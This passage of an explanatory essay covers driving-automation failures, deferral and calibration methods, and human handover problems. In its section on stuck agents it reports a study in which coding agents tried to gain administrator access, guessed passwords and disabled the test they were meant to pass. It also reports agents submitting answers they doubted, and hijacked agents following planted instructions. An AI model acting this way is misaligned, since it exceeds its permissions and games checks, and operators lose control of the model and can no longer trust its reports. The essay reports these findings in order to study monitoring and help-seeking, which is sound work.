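Johanna.be sent its findings to the Flemish transport ministry and RDW and asked both to reconsider their approvals. Xavier Lesenne, a spokesperson for the ministry, answered that the software is "a learning system" that adapts as it processes new information, and that the driver "remains 100% responsible". Lesenne added that, according to Tesla's data, the software has considerable potential to prevent accidents. RDW said it would consider the report in its monitoring but would have to evaluate all the relevant information thoroughly before drawing conclusions. For now, it requires safety reports from Tesla every month instead of every year.

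Tesla did not reply to Reuters, which reported the story. Earlier in September, Tesla had published a study concluding that cars using the system do not speed excessively and keep pace with surrounding traffic. That finding is compatible with Johanna.be's result, because traffic in a 30 zone may well be moving at 44.

The ministry's answer is correct about the law, but it depends on the driver knowing the limit. A driver who missed the sign will naturally look at the screen. In these zones the screen often showed 50, the same wrong limit that made the car drive too fast, so it misled the driver who was supposed to correct the car.

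Other European governments also objected. In September, ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on the Commission and member states to reject two of the system's speed functions. France had at first said it would oppose the technology in its existing form, then decided to run its own tests. Under pressure from France, Germany and others, Tesla tightened driver monitoring, reduced the speed margin and dropped the name Full Self-Driving. The margin now returns to zero each time the car starts, and above 130 km/h drivers must hold the wheel.

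On 4 December France announced that it would vote for EU-wide authorisation, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). It also asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads and a quick response to drivers' feedback. The vote is due on 15 December, and approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. By early December, twelve countries, including Italy, had accepted the Dutch approval, but Germany had not. Notebookcheck reports that the Commission still thought further technical changes were necessary. If the proposal fails, the existing national approvals expire after six months.

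A vote in favour would make separate national recognition unnecessary. Belgium ran its 5,000-kilometre test during that recognition stage, so countries that have not yet acted would lose a natural opportunity to check the software against their own rules. They could still test it afterwards, as Johanna.be did, but the cars would already be on the road.

### Roads in other countries

Studies suggest that a single system can learn to recognize road signs from several countries. In *Classification of Traffic Signs* (2018), Citlalli Gámez Serna and Yassine Ruichek combined more than 80,000 images from six European countries, including Belgium and the Netherlands, and sorted them into 164 types. Neural networks trained on part of this collection classified nearly all the test images correctly. But the test images came from the same six countries, so the study did not measure how well a network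 would do in a seventh. The networks also did not have to work out which speed limit applied after the next junction.

Moving to a new country can also affect how well a system detects ordinary objects. In *Train in Germany, Test in the USA* (2020), Yan Wang and colleagues found that software trained on German roads to locate cars in three dimensions did much worse on American roads, mainly because American cars are bigger. Because they had identified this difference, the researchers could recover much of the lost accuracy by correcting for the average size of local cars, which takes far less data than retraining from scratch.

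The best evidence that a system like Tesla's can struggle even when the language stays the same comes from Australia. *We took a self-driving car on the road for 100 days* (Zheng, 2026) describes daily drives in a Tesla Model Y in Queensland, where the signs are in English, as in most of the United States. In just over 100 days, the University of Queensland team recorded more than 500 safety-critical events, in which the driver had to intervene or the software revealed an important limitation. The car never completed a trip without an intervention.

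The car handled speed limits that apply only at certain times, such as those around schools, particularly badly, and the team had to intervene more than 90% of the time. Once the car did slow down for a school zone, but it was evening and the limit no longer applied. As in Brussels, the car had responded to a real sign, but its rule for when the sign applied was wrong.

The car also made errors unrelated to signs. It began weaving from side to side almost every time it approached a small bridge near Zheng's home. At a railway crossing where the car in front had stopped, Zheng braked hard because the Tesla might otherwise have stopped on the tracks. It also had difficulty where two lanes merge and drivers negotiate who goes first, and it mistook people on e-scooters for pedestrians.

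These figures do not give a crash rate, since Zheng's article does not relate them to the distance driven. It also does not compare them with the errors of human drivers, and the 500 events vary so much in severity that their total is hard to interpret. The results may not apply in Belgium, since RDW warns that even the American and European versions of the software are not comparable. Zheng also found the car more capable than many people realise, and often smoother than a human driver.

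Zheng's main conclusion is that most of the problems arose in everyday situations, not rare ones. If so, collecting more unusual events is a poor first priority, because the same school zone causes the same failure every weekday. Zheng proposes clearer lane markings and more frequent speed signs, which would give the software several chances to correct a misreading. In Belgium, a repeated 30 sign would help a car that had stopped applying the limit at a junction, but not one that reads every sign and still uses the limit on its map.

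### Closed lanes and traffic police

Roadworks can make a familiar road unfamiliar to a self-driving car for a few hours. In 2026, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove into closed motorway lanes in areas where the company had operated for years. Waymo's filing with the US road safety regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), lists six events in April in which cars passed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and entered planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into active work lanes.

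Waymo said that in some cases the software failed to recognise the construction zone, and in others it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the motorway. The second is an error in how the car acts, so better sign recognition would not prevent it. A June update addressed both causes and made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave its remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one. Motorway trips resumed on 25 June.

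The problem came back in the autumn. CarScoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The June update had not eliminated such incidents, and it is impossible to tell whether it made them rarer without knowing how many motorway miles the cars drove before and after it.

On 6 November, a Waymo car in San Francisco encountered a traffic break, a manoeuvre in which police cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights flashing to hold back the traffic behind them. The robotaxi tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. A map could not have shown the restriction, because it applied only where the police cars were.

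California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways on 11 November. According to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the department called the operations an "imminent hazard" because cars kept entering construction zones with workers in them. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo then suspended motorway trips in its other cities.

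On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering what appears to be its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Such a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, and the repair can be a software update. Waymo had no repair yet for the problem with closed lanes, so it kept the cars off motorways. Narrowing the operational design domain in this way is a dependable remedy for a failure to generalise, but passengers lose the faster routes.

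The second recall concerned junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November.

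An officer directing traffic at a junction creates a concept shift that may last only a few minutes. A green light normally means "go", but the officer's signals now override it. If a lorry hides the officer, the camera's view again resembles an ordinary junction with a green light, even though the officer is still in charge. The software has to keep a record that the officer is there, and also detect when the officer has actually left.

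Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, and says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Both that figure and the regulator's concern can be justified, because the crash rate averages over millions of ordinary miles, while the ban concerns the few places where people are working on the road and rely on drivers to stay out.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the journalist Hogan recalls moving to California and being confused by a traffic break, in which a police car weaves across the motorway, but slowing down and staying behind the car anyway. A robotaxi could do the same without a rule about traffic breaks if its software treated a weaving police car as a reason to slow down.

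## Can the system tell when it needs help?

A robotaxi that slows down behind a weaving police car gains time to call a remote assistant, but something has to trigger the call. Unlike a driver watching the road, an on-call assistant can't help until the call arrives.

Researchers use the term "deferral" for a system's decision to pass a case to a person. To defer well, a system has to estimate how likely it is to be wrong, which is hard to get right, and then apply a simple rule for how much risk justifies asking for help.

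### When asking is worth the cost

Suppose an error costs 1, asking a person costs c, and the person always answers correctly. If the system's best answer has probability p of being right, acting on it costs nothing with probability p and 1 with probability 1 − p. On average, acting costs

p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p

Asking costs c in every case. The system should therefore ask when c is smaller than 1 − p, or in other words when

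p < 1 − c

This is Chow's rule, named after the engineer C. K. Chow, who set out the trade-off between errors and rejected cases in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

For example, if a wrong payment costs €200 to fix and a clerk's check costs €10, c is 10/200, or 0.05, and a payment agent should ask whenever its confidence is below 95%. At 90% confidence, acting without a check costs €20 on average, twice the price of the check. At 98%, it costs €4, so the agent should make the payment without asking.

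The confidence a system needs before acting without help rises with the stakes. If an error is 10,000 times as bad as a call for help, the system should ask unless it is at least 99.99% sure. Developers will struggle to confirm that a system claiming 99.99% confidence is right that often. They would need about 30,000 cases at that confidence level without a single error, by the 3/n rule from the Belgian road test.

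*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system does not need an exact probability. If c is 0.2, the threshold is 80%, so confidence levels of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. Confidence that hovers around the threshold is a bigger problem, because a car might repeatedly request help and then cancel. Larwood and colleagues suggest hysteresis for this kind of instability. For example, the car could ask for help when its confidence falls below 95% but cancel only when it rises above 97%.

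### When the confidence is wrong

Chow's rule assumes that the system's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often it is right. For example, it rains on about 70% of the days for which a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

Suppose c is 0.05, so asking for help 20 times is as bad as making one error. A system that reports 97% confidence on 1,000 cases but is right on only 80% of them will act every time and make 200 errors. Asking about all 1,000 would have been as bad as 50 errors. Too little confidence is also wasteful. A system that reports 90% confidence on 1,000 cases but is right on 99% of them will ask every time, which is as bad as 50 errors, to avoid making 10.

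*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. It proposed a separate threshold for each type of answer, which helps if, for example, a classifier is overconfident about speed signs but not about stop signs.

Coding agents can be badly overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks, then asked each how likely its finished work was to be correct. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 77%, but it succeeded on 22% of the tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated 73% and succeeded on 35%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% and succeeded on 27%.

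Developers can correct an average like this by rescaling a model's estimates to match its results. For GPT-5.2-Codex, rescaling almost eliminated the calibration error. But a useful confidence estimate also has to separate good answers from bad ones, and the model had given its failures nearly the same estimates as its successes. The three models scored between 0.51 and 0.58 at ranking successes above failures, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. After rescaling, GPT-5.2-Codex's estimate would be about 35% for nearly every task, and Chow's rule would send nearly every task to a person.

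The estimates also depended on the reviewing model's instructions. When Kaddour and colleagues told it to look for bugs instead of asking whether the work was correct, the share of failed tasks with an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. The change lowered all of GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by about the same amount. It lowered the other two models' estimates for failures more than those for successes, but with 100 tasks that difference could be due to chance.

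### Why language models guess

Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that this rewards guessing, since a guess can only help. It proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, which is Chow's rule, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. With a threshold of 90%, an error loses 9 points, so a model that is exactly 90% sure breaks even on average if it answers (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0).

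In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested whether small open models follow such an instruction. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the wording rather than the threshold. In an earlier test that Moon describes, four frontier models declined more questions as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored higher by declining every question.

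An ordinary program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. It asks the model whether its answer is correct, uses past results to convert the reply into a probability, and passes on only answers whose probability is above the threshold. Moon calibrated such a program on one set of trivia questions and used it on another with a 75% threshold. The program scored worse than it would have by declining every question. It applied the threshold correctly, but the calibration did not carry over to the new questions.

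Training can improve a model's estimates of whether it will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent in a simulated environment for confidence that matched the final outcome of its task. The agent's calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. It became good at identifying from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was worse at distinguishing a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task, which it would need to do to call for help halfway through.

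### Unclear cases and new ones

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes two reasons to withhold an answer. A case may be ambiguous, like a muddy sign that could be a 30 or an 80, or novel, like a type of sign that was not in the training data.

A confidence threshold is the simplest method and works best on ambiguous cases. The classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and the system asks for help if the highest one is below the threshold. With the muddy sign, "30" might get 55% and "80" 40%. But the probabilities have to add up to 100% across the answers the classifier knows, so a completely new sign may still get 99% for "50".

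Calibration often gets worse on unfamiliar data too. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a large 2019 study in which corrections made after training fell short once the data shifted. Newer models may do better. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that calibration stayed much more stable under shift in recent image classifiers than in older ones.

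Unfamiliar cases need a different measurement, called out-of-distribution detection. One version measures how far a new image is from the training data. A neural network turns each training image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar lists. The system computes the new image's embedding and measures its distance from the nearest training embeddings. If that distance is greater than it is for, say, 99% of ordinary test images, the system raises an alarm.

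An input's distance from the training data is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A car in an unusual colour may be far from the training data but easy to avoid. A country road in Wallonia with no speed limit sign may look just like the Flemish roads in the training data, although its speed limit is different.

Another method is to train several models from different starting points or on different data, and have the system ask for help when their answers differ. In the 2019 study, such groups stayed better calibrated under shift than single models with corrections.

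Agreement between models is reassuring only if they make different mistakes. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, the three models predicted whether a task would succeed before starting work. They agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. A system that asked for help only when the models disagreed would have missed most of the failures.

### One real alarm in a hundred

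A detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary scenes sounds accurate. Suppose it also catches 95% of unfamiliar scenes, and 1 scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar. In 10,000 scenes, it will raise

1 × 0.95 ≈ 1 real alarm
9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 106 is real. Improving the detector's catch rate from 95% to 100% would hardly change this. To make half the alarms real, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

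Whether 100 false alarms are too many depends on c. If every missed scene leads to an error, answering an alarm is worthwhile when the error is at least 106 times as bad as the call. This may be true of a possible collision with a pedestrian, but not of a wrongly filed expense claim. The number of people needed to answer the calls is a separate problem.

One remedy is to wait for a second alarm. If false alarms in successive camera frames were independent, the chance of two in a row would be 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, so there would be about one false alarm for each real one. But successive frames are almost identical, so whatever caused a false alarm in one will probably cause another in the next. Another remedy is a first response that doesn't require a person. For example, a car can slow down at every alarm and call a person only if the alarm persists.

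### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a list of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the list contains the right one. Suppose developers want a road-sign classifier's list to contain the right answer at least 95% of the time, and they have 99 labelled signs that the classifier did not train on.

1. For each sign, they calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer. A high score means that the classifier did badly.
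2. They sort the 99 scores and take the 95th smallest. Suppose it is 0.80.
3. For a new sign, the system lists every answer with a score of 0.80 or less, which means a probability of at least 20%.
4. If the list contains exactly one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise it asks for help.

For the muddy sign, both "30" (55%) and "80" (40%) go on the list, so the system asks.

The guarantee holds even for a bad classifier, as long as the 99 old signs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have appeared is equally likely. The new sign's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case the right answer is on the list. A bad classifier will produce long lists, so the system will often request help.

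Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If the 99 signs come from Flanders and the new one from Wallonia, the new score is likely to be unusually high, and the true success rate may be well below 95%. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) states the guarantee for data drawn independently from one distribution, a slightly stricter condition than exchangeability. Data from a car that crosses a border violates both conditions.

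The guarantee also holds only on average. If 2% of signs are of an unfamiliar type, the list could omit the right answer for every one of them and still include it 95% of the time overall, as long as it did so for 97% of the others. The system may therefore meet its target without asking for help when it most needs it.

### When the person is also fallible

Chow's rule treats the person as always right. Learning to defer drops this assumption and also estimates how likely the person is to be wrong about the case. If that probability is h, asking costs c + h on average, and the system should ask only when

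c + h < 1 − p

Suppose a model is 90% likely to be right about a blurred X-ray and the penalty for asking a radiologist, c, is 0.05. Chow's rule would send the image to the radiologist, since the expected loss is 0.10 from acting and 0.05 from asking. But if radiologists are wrong about 20% of images this blurred, the expected loss from asking is 0.25, so the system should keep the case. On a sharp image where the model is also 90% reliable and radiologists are wrong only 1% of the time, the expected loss from asking is 0.06, so the system should ask. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the penalty for asking vary from case to case, and adding h, the expert's chance of error, to that penalty gives the rule above.

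Developers can train the model and the deferral rule together, so that the model focuses on cases people find hard and leaves the easy ones to people. This looks promising for today's models, because *Humanity's First Exam* found that they were weakest at visual tasks that people did well.

The method needs records of people's decisions on the same cases, which are expensive to collect. It also assumes that people will perform as they did when the records were made. A driver may judge the speed limit well in tests but poorly in a car whose screen shows 50 in a 30 zone.

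### A robot that calls for help

*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several robots work on their own and call a shared human operator when something seems to be going wrong. The detector, FLOAT, is a version of the distance method. It turns the robot's camera footage so far into a sequence of embeddings and compares the sequence with 50 human demonstrations of the task. If even the closest demonstration is too different, FLOAT calls the operator.

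The researchers tested FLOAT on four tasks, including hanging a mug on a holder and folding a towel. In each round, they used 30 runs to set the threshold and another 30 to test it. They measured accuracy by averaging the share of failed runs in which the detector raised an alarm and the share of successful runs in which it didn't.

FLOAT caught 98% of failures when pouring marbles into a bowl and raised no alarm in 91% of successful runs. On the mug task, it caught 78% of failures and raised no alarm in 82% of successful runs, an accuracy of about 80%. The paper reports an average accuracy of nearly 95% over the four tasks, which is hard to reconcile with these results, because even perfect scores on the other two tasks would give an average of just under 94%.

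Comparing whole sequences helped a great deal. A simpler detector that measured only how far the current moment was from the demonstrations was 52% accurate on the mug task, little better than chance, and raised false alarms in about two-thirds of successful runs. Another method, based on conformal prediction, also raised many false alarms. Yu and colleagues suspect the runs did not meet that method's assumptions because the robot started from random positions in a large workspace.

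FLOAT raised a false alarm when the robot took unusually long to grasp a mug that it eventually hung correctly, and it sometimes detected an early failure only after a delay. It responds once a run has departed from the demonstrations, so the operator may arrive after the mug has fallen. It also cannot monitor a task that nobody has demonstrated, because it needs demonstrations for comparison.

### Agents that guess instead of asking

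Even a highly capable software agent may have to ask for help when its instructions are incomplete. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five essential facts removed or obscured. For example, one task was to count "quick pit stops", but the instructions didn't specify how short a stop had to be. The agents could ask a simulated colleague for help, but it answered only questions about the missing or obscured facts.

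The table shows how often each model completed a task in at least one of three attempts, first with all the facts and then when it had to ask for the missing ones.

| Model | Database tasks, all facts given | Database tasks, had to ask | Programming tasks, all facts given | Programming tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
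| **GPT-5.4** | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| **GPT-5.3-Codex** | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The test is strict, because an agent that asks about three out of four gaps still fails. But the agents often missed most of the gaps. On the database tasks, GPT-5.4 resolved 23% of the gaps and Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61%.

The models failed in different ways. The GPT models usually adopted a wrong assumption and carried on confidently, so the option to ask for help made little difference. Claude Opus 4.6 more often wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. A better confidence estimate might help the GPT models, but Claude had already expressed doubt and did not act on it.

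Models also differ in how often they ask for clarification. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

A system that asks more often also needs to ask about the right things. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave four frontier models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, and withheld some facts that would change the best plan and some that would not. The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that did not.

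Developers can train models to ask useful questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller open model for each question that addressed a real gap and penalised it for irrelevant or repeated ones. After training, the model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks.

### Agents that carry on when they are stuck

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have all the information they need but meet an obstacle that only a person can remove. It introduces faults, such as a read-only folder, into 102 solvable programming tasks and defines, for each lasting fault, what an agent would have to observe to establish that it was stuck. By step 5 of one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had failed to edit a file, found that the administrator owned the folder and failed to change the permissions,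 which was enough to establish that it was stuck. It kept trying, attempted to gain administrator access, disabled the test it was supposed to pass and stopped only when it ran out of steps.

Eight models collected enough evidence to show that they needed outside help in 98.6% of the runs that required it, after an average of 7.5 steps. They then made about 39 more attempts on average, and 34% of the runs used up the full 80 steps. All the unsafe actions the researchers detected in these runs, such as guessing passwords, came after the models had this evidence.

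Agents given a dedicated tool for requesting help, and told to use it for problems of this kind, used up all their steps in 6.7% of runs, down from 34.0% without it. They took unsafe actions after the evidence was complete in 0.7% of runs, down from 3.9%. Even without the tool, agents could stop and report that they had not verified their work, so the improvement probably came from making a request for help a normal way to finish.

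The tool also led to some unnecessary requests for help. In ten runs, an agent asked for help with a temporary fault that would have cleared on a retry. Nine of those runs involved GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on temporary faults fell from 70% to 64%.

### What an outside monitor can add

All the methods so far, except a detector that runs separately, depend on the system to produce the warning. A system that has broken down may be unable to send one, which is why designers use watchdogs. A hijacked system may still be highly confident. For example, an agent following a planted instruction to make a payment can be 99% confident that it is making the payment correctly. When a system fails to generalise, the features that produce the wrong answer may also produce high confidence in it.

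An outside monitor watches the system and can call a person without the system's cooperation. Chen and colleagues tested a simple rule-based monitor on Qwen3-Coder-30B, a model that rarely used the help tool. When the monitor detected a pattern such as a refused edit followed by a refused change of permissions, it reminded the agent to review what it could still do and offered a partly completed request for help. The agent then requested help in 42.5% of the runs that needed it, up from 16.3%. Because the researchers removed the obstacle after each accepted request, the share of successful repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. On tasks without obstacles, the success rate hardly changed.

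This monitor left the agent to decide whether to ask for help, and the agent still did not ask in more than half of the runs. The monitor would also offer little protection against a hijacked agent, which could ignore the reminder. To protect against hijacking, the monitor must be able to contact a person or block an action itself, and the agent must not be able to change the monitor's rules or records.

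Hendrickx and colleagues note that a fully separate detector works with any model and shows why the system withheld an answer. However, it cannot learn from the model's mistakes, so engineers typically use it only to detect novel inputs.

A monitor is more useful if it has information that the system lacks or ignores. In the Brussels test, the Tesla read the 30 signs but used a limit of 50. A monitor that compared the two numbers could have warned the driver without estimating confidence. It would also give false alarms, for instance when the camera read a sign meant for an exit lane.

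Operators can learn from how often an agent asks for approval. If it normally asks 20 times a day and suddenly stops, they should find out why. The agent may have improved, or an attacker may have disabled its requests.

Random checks can find errors that no detector flags, including errors caused by a rule change, such as a lower limit for approving expense claims. If 5% of the software's approvals are now wrong, a manager who checks 60 of them at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

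## How well do people take control when the system fails?

A manager who checks a sample of a program's approvals can take all afternoon, but the driver whose computer lost power on the Belgian motorway had a few seconds to notice the chime, understand that the steering assistance had stopped, decide whether to brake or hold the lane, and act. The driver then had to stabilise the car, which means returning it to a steady speed and position after the first, often clumsy, correction.

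A handover can fail at any of these five steps, and a fix for one may not help with the next. For example, a louder chime helps the driver notice sooner but doesn't indicate what has failed.

### The ironies of automation

Much of the research on handovers goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about factory and power plant operators who watch automatic controls and step in when something goes wrong. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operators. These remaining tasks tend to be the hardest part of the job, and they come up when the process is already behaving strangely.

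Automation also takes away the practice that operators need for these hard cases. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while beginners overshoot the target and overcorrect repeatedly. This skill fades without use, so a veteran who has only watched a screen for years may handle the controls like a beginner. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had learned by controlling plants manually, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

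Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators who ran a plant manually sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who takes control in an emergency has to act without that preparation.

People are also bad at watching for rare faults. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happened. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. It is also unclear how operators are supposed to judge whether a computer's decisions are right if it was installed because it makes better decisions than they do.

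Bainbridge argues that the response has to be automatic if a failure becomes dangerous within seconds. When people have to respond, they need regular practice, either by running the process manually for part of each shift or by using a simulator. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, which conflicts with graceful degradation. A car that quietly compensates for a weakening sensor may give its driver no sign of trouble until it no longer can.

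### Drivers who stop watching

Bainbridge's argument covers several problems that researchers now treat separately. Complacency means people stop watching a system because it has worked well so far. Automation bias means they accept its answer over better evidence of their own. Loss of skill means they can no longer do the task as well as before. Eye tracking may detect complacency in a driver, but it will not detect automation bias in a nurse who is looking at a wrong prediction.

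The best-documented case of complacency is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. According to the official investigation, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it.

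The car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if braking could soften a crash but not prevent it, so at that point the response depended on the operator.

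The operator was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the woman.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and described the actual operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. It also criticised Uber, which had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one and disabled the car's original collision warning and automatic braking during tests. A camera filmed the operator, but the company rarely checked the recordings.

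The crash happened well within Bainbridge's half-hour limit, so shorter shifts alone would probably not have prevented it. Experts can also become complacent. DSHR's Blog's *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (2026) gives the example of Raffi Krikorian, who once ran Uber's self-driving division, where his team trained drivers to intervene. He later used Tesla's driving software for about three years. One day the steering wheel jerked during a turn, he took control, and the car hit a wall. He still does not know exactly what the software was doing.

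The same post cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, which found that drivers became over six times as likely to check their phones after using adaptive cruise control for a month. Google had seen similar behaviour when it lent self-driving cars to employees for commuting. Cameras recorded some employees climbing into the back seat while the car was moving. Around 2014, Google gave up on handovers to the driver and began designing a car without a steering wheel.

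The obvious remedy is to monitor operators' attention, and this has to happen during the drive. After the Tempe crash, Uber restored the second operator and began monitoring attention in real time. The NTSB judged that these changes began to address the problem, but that doesn't show that they prevent crashes.

A monitor that only gives warnings may not be enough. Wang and colleagues cite the 2016 death of a Tesla driver whose car drove under a lorry crossing the road. Autopilot, the company's earlier driver-assistance system, had been on for 37 minutes of the trip. The driver's hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. A monitor is harder to ignore if the car slows down and stops when the driver does not respond.

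### Trusting a wrong prediction

People can pay close attention and still accept a wrong answer. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an article by the researchers who ran the experiment, describes how they tested 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. An AI tool showed them a predicted chance of an emergency, annotations on the patient's vital signs, both or neither.

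Participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A score 100% worse would mean that participants could not tell the two groups apart, and anything beyond that would mean that they were more worried about the patients who were not emergencies than about those who were.

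Some of the misleading predictions were about cases that participants handled easily without AI, so a lack of skill or information does not explain the errors. Annotating the relevant data did not protect participants from being misled by a wrong prediction, which is discouraging for designers who hope that people will catch errors if the system shows its evidence.

Nearly all the participants were students, and none was treating a real patient. The figures also come from the best and worst predictions, so they do not show whether the tool helps overall. At the midpoints of the two ranges, the benefits would outweigh the harm if fewer than about a third of the predictions were badly misleading. But that calculation treats all errors as equally serious, even though a missed emergency can kill someone.

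Having nurses record their own rating before they see the prediction might help. This takes longer, but it would show when they disagree with the AI. The researchers recommend testing people and AI together, including on cases where the AI fails, because neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicted who would recover from its mistakes.

### Skills that fade

The best-known recent evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI tools can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced such a tool in late 2021.

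The share of examinations that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

However, the researchers could not randomise patients between the two periods, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed. In the second period, examinations done with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the original 28.4%, even though earlier randomised trials had generally found that AI raises detection. This suggests that such changes, and not only fading skill, may explain the lower detection rate.

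Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may still have had the skill but searched less carefully after getting used to a tool that pointed things out. If so, the problem would be closer to complacency, and reminders might help more than retraining. The study cannot separate these explanations.

### Air France 447

The crew of Air France flight 447 noticed at once that the automation had stopped but did not work out what was happening. The plane was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012), ice crystals had probably blocked the three probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected.

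The French accident investigation agency, BEA, used the flight recorders to reconstruct what followed. One co-pilot immediately said he had the controls, and 11 seconds after the disconnection the other said they had lost the speed readings. But the co-pilot at the controls had raised the nose, so the plane was climbing and losing speed. The other co-pilot asked him several times to descend.

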